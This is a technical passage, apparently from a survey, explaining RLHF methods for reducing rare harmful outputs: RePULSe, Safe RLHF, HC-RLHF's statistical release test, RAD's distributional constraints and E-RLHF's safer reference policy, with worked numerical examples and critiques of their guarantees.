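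$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{-b\,r(y)}}{\sum_z\pi(z)\,e^{-b\,r(z)}}.$$

This is the current policy tilted towards low rewards, and the constant $b$ sets the strength of the tilt. (The paper calls it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million and scores −5, while all other outputs score 3. With $b=2$, the tilt multiplies the odds of the failure by $e^{16}$, about 9 million, so the failure makes up 90% of the target.

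The target includes the factor $\pi(y)$, so it gives more weight to failures the policy is relatively likely to produce than to absurd ones it would almost never produce. The target also changes as the policy improves. In limited tests, a target based on the original model worked worse.

Sampling from $\rho$ exactly is as impractical as sampling from the tilted optimum, so RePULSe trains the second model, called the proposal $q$, to approximate it. Each training step then has four parts:

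1. The proposal writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. Each answer gets an importance weight of $\pi(y)e^{-b\,r(y)}/q(y)$, and the method rescales the weights for each prompt so that they sum to one.
3. The weighted answers serve to update the proposal, so that it matches the target more closely.
4. The policy writes its own answers, and both sets of answers contribute to its update.

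In the example above, suppose the proposal produces the failure and a good answer with probability 0.3 each, and the policy produces that good answer with probability 0.2. If the proposal produces one of each, the failure gets 98% of the weight. The weights correct for a proposal that still produces too many good answers, but they can't make up for a failure it never produces.

The policy follows the combined gradient

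$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-V)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The left-hand term is REINFORCE, and the added term lowers the log-probability of outputs drawn from the target distribution. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, and values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Larger values lowered the average return too much, and smaller ones did little to reduce failures. If all outputs score the same, the target distribution equals the policy and the added term averages to zero.

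In the tabular two-output model, the added term lowers the log-odds of failure at a rate of $2\alpha(\rho(B)-p)$, where $\rho(B)$ is the share of undesired outputs in the target. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $b=30$, this share stays close to 1 until $p$ falls to about $10^{-13}$. Reducing $p$ from one in a thousand to one in a million then takes about 35 units of training time, compared with 500,000 for the plain policy gradient. This calculation assumes a proposal that already matches the target, and finding one is the main difficulty in practice.

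#### Design choices that mattered

Zhao and colleagues originally planned to use REINFORCE on the low-scoring samples too, with the average reward of those samples as the baseline, but this worked badly. If the samples score −7 and −5, the answers with −5 are above average, so training makes them more likely, and the policy soon learned to write bad answers that weren't quite the worst. Lowering the probability of all the low-scoring samples avoids this, although lowering the probability of an unlikely output can also make the most likely output more probable through the squeezing effect.

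The proposal $q$ should cover many kinds of failure, so it is trained to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,q)$, which is large if $q$ misses any common part of the target $\rho$. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\rho)$, can be small even if the proposal repeats a single failure. Under a simpler training rule, if all the proposal's answers to a prompt were identical, the update made that answer even more likely. The researchers chose a rule that subtracts a term to cancel this update.

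Angell and colleagues also draw failures from a modified model, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* obtains one by perturbing the original model's parameters. But both use the modified model only to measure failures.

### What RePULSe achieved in larger tests

The main experiments trained two small chat models on 20,000 adversarial and ordinary prompts. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold.

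| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad output | −5 | −7 |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Runs with different random seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Test answers per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

As in the two-token experiment, every method drew the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made two passes through the prompts while the others made four. The comparison methods were PPO, REINFORCE with and without a reward transformation, and a version of RePULSe that used the policy itself as the proposal.

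Zhao and colleagues plotted each method's rate of bad outputs against its average return (the reward minus the KL penalty). With the Llama model, RePULSe produced bad outputs less often than the alternatives at a given return. With SmolLM, it had an advantage only where the rate of bad outputs was already low. RePULSe's advantage grew in both settings when the methods were compared at equal numbers of policy updates instead of equal numbers of samples. RePULSe also appeared to make the models more resistant to adversarial prompts.

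Failure rates in these tests seem to have been roughly 0.01% for SmolLM and 0.3% for Llama. The paper also measured CVaR at those fractions, which were chosen so that the scores resembled those below the thresholds. At 0.01%, one test run would contain about five failures, so these experiments can't show what happens at failure rates near one in a million.

#### How much return does a lower failure rate cost?

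Zhao and colleagues point out that, with a KL penalty, the policy with the highest return gives undesired outputs a positive probability $p^*$, so any policy with a lower failure rate must have a lower return.

The formula for the penalised objective shows how small this loss could be. A policy $\pi$ falls short of the best return by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If it removes all undesired outputs and keeps the others in proportion, it loses

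$$-\beta\log(1-p^*)\approx\beta p^*.$$

With $\beta=2$ and $p^*=0.3\%$, the loss is 0.006 points. If the loss is larger in practice, it is because the network cannot remove the undesired outputs without affecting others, or because training stopped before reaching the best trade-off.

The extra computation can be a bigger drawback. RePULSe takes roughly twice as long per step as ordinary training, so it helps only if using that time for more policy updates would bring little further improvement. When weaker KL penalties slowed convergence, RePULSe could still beat other methods after two passes each, but it fell far behind those that made four. Zhao and colleagues expect it to outperform them eventually with enough computation.

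They also expect the search to be harder for well-trained models, because these rarely produce bad outputs for the proposal to learn from. The proposal is trained to be harmful, so a capable one could do damage if someone stole or leaked it.

RePULSe also depends on the reward model. A harmful answer with a high score has almost no weight in the target, so the added term doesn't lower its probability and may raise it. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because they used the same reward model to count failures.

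### Safe RLHF and the limit on average cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) earlier treated safety as a constraint in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. Because the cost model was also trained on the safety labels, it tends to give harmful answers scores above zero and safe answers scores below zero.

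The original goal was to maximise the reward while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the average cost:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]+d\le0.$$

Here $c$ is the cost and $d$ is a safety margin. Training enforces the limit through a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of cost. The policy learns from $r-\lambda c$, and $\lambda$ rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. At $\lambda=2$, an answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1 counts the same as a harmless answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.

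Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B significantly more helpful and more harmless after three rounds of training, each with new data. The training also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a method with a fixed penalty for harm.

Limiting the average cost still does not limit $p$. Suppose each safe answer has a cost of −9 and each harmful one has a cost of 1. With $d=0$, the model satisfies the constraint even if 90% of its answers are harmful, because each safe answer offsets nine harmful ones. The average also runs over prompts, so very safe answers to cooking questions can offset dangerous answers to other questions.

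If every harmful answer had a cost of 1 and every other answer a cost of 0, the average cost would equal $\bar p$, the average failure rate over prompts. But the multiplier $\lambda$ can rise only when the sampled answers include failures. With a limit of one in a million and batches of 1,000 answers, a model at the limit would produce a failure in only about one batch in 1,000. Once the estimated cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, which weakens the pressure to lower $\bar p$ further.

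### A statistical test before release

A model that seems to meet the limit during training may exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test for this. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts, trains a candidate model on the rest, and then measures the cost of the candidate's answers to the unused prompts. For $m$ answers with average cost $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, Student's t-test gives an upper bound on the true average:

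$$U=\bar c+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}.$$

The factor $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from a standard table and depends on $\delta$, the accepted risk of error. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model. With 4,000 answers, an average of −0.2, a standard deviation of 5 and $\delta=10\%$, $U$ is about −0.1, so the model meets a limit of zero.

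To make the model more likely to pass the test, training constrains the average cost plus a multiple of the cost's standard deviation, which is stricter than constraining the average alone. The multiple shrinks as the batches and the test set grow. The added term guards against errors in estimating the average cost, but not against a few very harmful outputs.

Under the theorem, the probability that the method returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$. The theorem assumes a normally distributed sample mean, which is approximately right for large samples unless rare, extreme costs matter. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompt as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that new phrasings or attacks could weaken the guarantee.

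The guarantee applies only to the cost model's average score. Suppose the cost model scores safe answers −1 and harmful ones 10, and the probability $p$ of a harmful answer is one in 10,000. The true average is about −0.999, so the model correctly passes, but it would still produce about 100,000 harmful answers in a billion uses.

Applying the t-test to a cost of 0 or 1 wouldn't solve this. If 4,000 answers contain no failures, the standard deviation is zero, so the test's upper bound on $\bar p$ is also zero, while the exact 95% bound is 0.075%. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper offers as an alternative for bounded costs, doesn't assume normality but gives a bound of 1.9%.

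The limit is hard to interpret because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point. An average cost of zero therefore doesn't correspond to a definite level of harm.

#### How the test performed

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and $\delta=10\%$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit on a large separate test set. This result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 9.5%, so it only just supports the promised maximum of 10%. In single trials with Llama-3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

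GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, a difference that could be due to chance. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, so the extra caution didn't reduce helpfulness here. However, 100 prompts are too few to detect a change in rare failures.

### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

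*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) compares the trained policy's entire distribution of costs with the reference policy's, to control the worst outcomes directly. The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the trained policy is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost level. If failures are exactly the outputs above some cost, dominance guarantees that the average failure rate doesn't rise above its starting value.

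Their training method, RAD, uses a softer condition. Let $Q(u)$ be the cost that a fraction $u$ of outputs don't exceed. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(u)-Q_\pi(u),\,0\big)\,du\ge\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the required total improvement. The integral adds up the improvements but ignores any parts of the distribution that get worse. For example, suppose the reference policy has a cost of 5 on 0.1% of outputs and 0 on the rest. A trained policy with a cost of 5 on 1% of outputs and −1 on the rest achieves a total of 0.99. It would satisfy $\kappa=0.9$ even though failures are ten times as common. The paper notes that the integral alone doesn't certify dominance.

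Developers can weight the integral towards the highest costs. Equal weights give the average cost, and putting all the weight on the worst fraction gives CVaR. In the example, putting all the weight on the worst 1% would make the total improvement zero, so the policy would violate the condition. But RAD still estimates both distributions from samples, so a failure that never appears in the samples doesn't affect the estimate.

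On the BeaverTails dataset, RAD produced more harmless answers than Safe RLHF while staying competitive in helpfulness. It was also more robust on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data.

#### When controlling the worst cases costs too much

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied the trade-offs of such control in simulated robots. Each attempt at a task had a cost budget of 25. With five standard algorithms that limit average cost, the worst tenth of attempts averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the resulting policies also exceeded the budget on average across all attempts. On a navigation task, one algorithm had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of attempts averaged 139.

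For the task of navigating among many hazards, the researchers then tried stricter constraints, including some based on CVaR. None brought the worst tenth within budget, and stronger penalties made the robots nearly useless at the task. In two tasks where robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget without ruining performance, including an ordinary limit on average cost with a lower budget.

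Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control works when a policy can reliably produce attempts that are both safe and successful. By analogy, a language model may lose little helpfulness if it already gives safe, helpful answers often, but it may lose much more if refusing is its only reliable way to be safe. However, these results come from robot simulations and concern the worst tenth of outcomes, which are far more common than one-in-a-million failures.

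### A safer reference policy

The KL penalty usually keeps the policy close to a model that sometimes answers harmful requests. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) proposes E-RLHF, which changes the reference for harmful prompts only. It computes the reference probabilities as if the prompt began with an instruction to follow community guidelines and ethical standards. The policy still receives the original prompt.

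If $x$ is a harmful prompt and $x_s$ its safer version, the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x_s)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the instruction lowers the reference model's failure rate on a prompt from 10% to 1%, without changing the mix of answers within the desired and undesired groups, the odds of failure at the optimum fall by a factor of 11. This is equivalent to adding $\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x_s)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$ to the reward for each answer. For an answer that the instruction makes ten times less likely, this reduces the reward by $2.3\beta$, which is small when the KL penalty is weak.

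Su and colleagues argue that the usual penalty preserves harmful answers because the reference model gives them positive probability. Their change makes these answers rarer, but they remain possible for the same reason.

They tested the idea with DPO, which uses the same reference probabilities, and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to label the harmful prompts. On HarmBench requests without any jailbreak, 27.5% of answers were harmful after ordinary DPO and 23.5% after the modified version. Averaged over eleven kinds of request, most of them jailbreaks, the rate was 42.0% with ordinary DPO and 37.0% with the modified version. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, the modified version scored 6.6, compared with 6.8 for ordinary DPO and 6.3 for the model before DPO.

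The method needs no extra training samples, but it needs a reliable way to identify harmful prompts. Adding the instruction to the reference for all prompts made the model less safe. The tests used only the most likely token at each step, so they measured how many prompts produced a harmful default answer, not how often the model would fail under random sampling.
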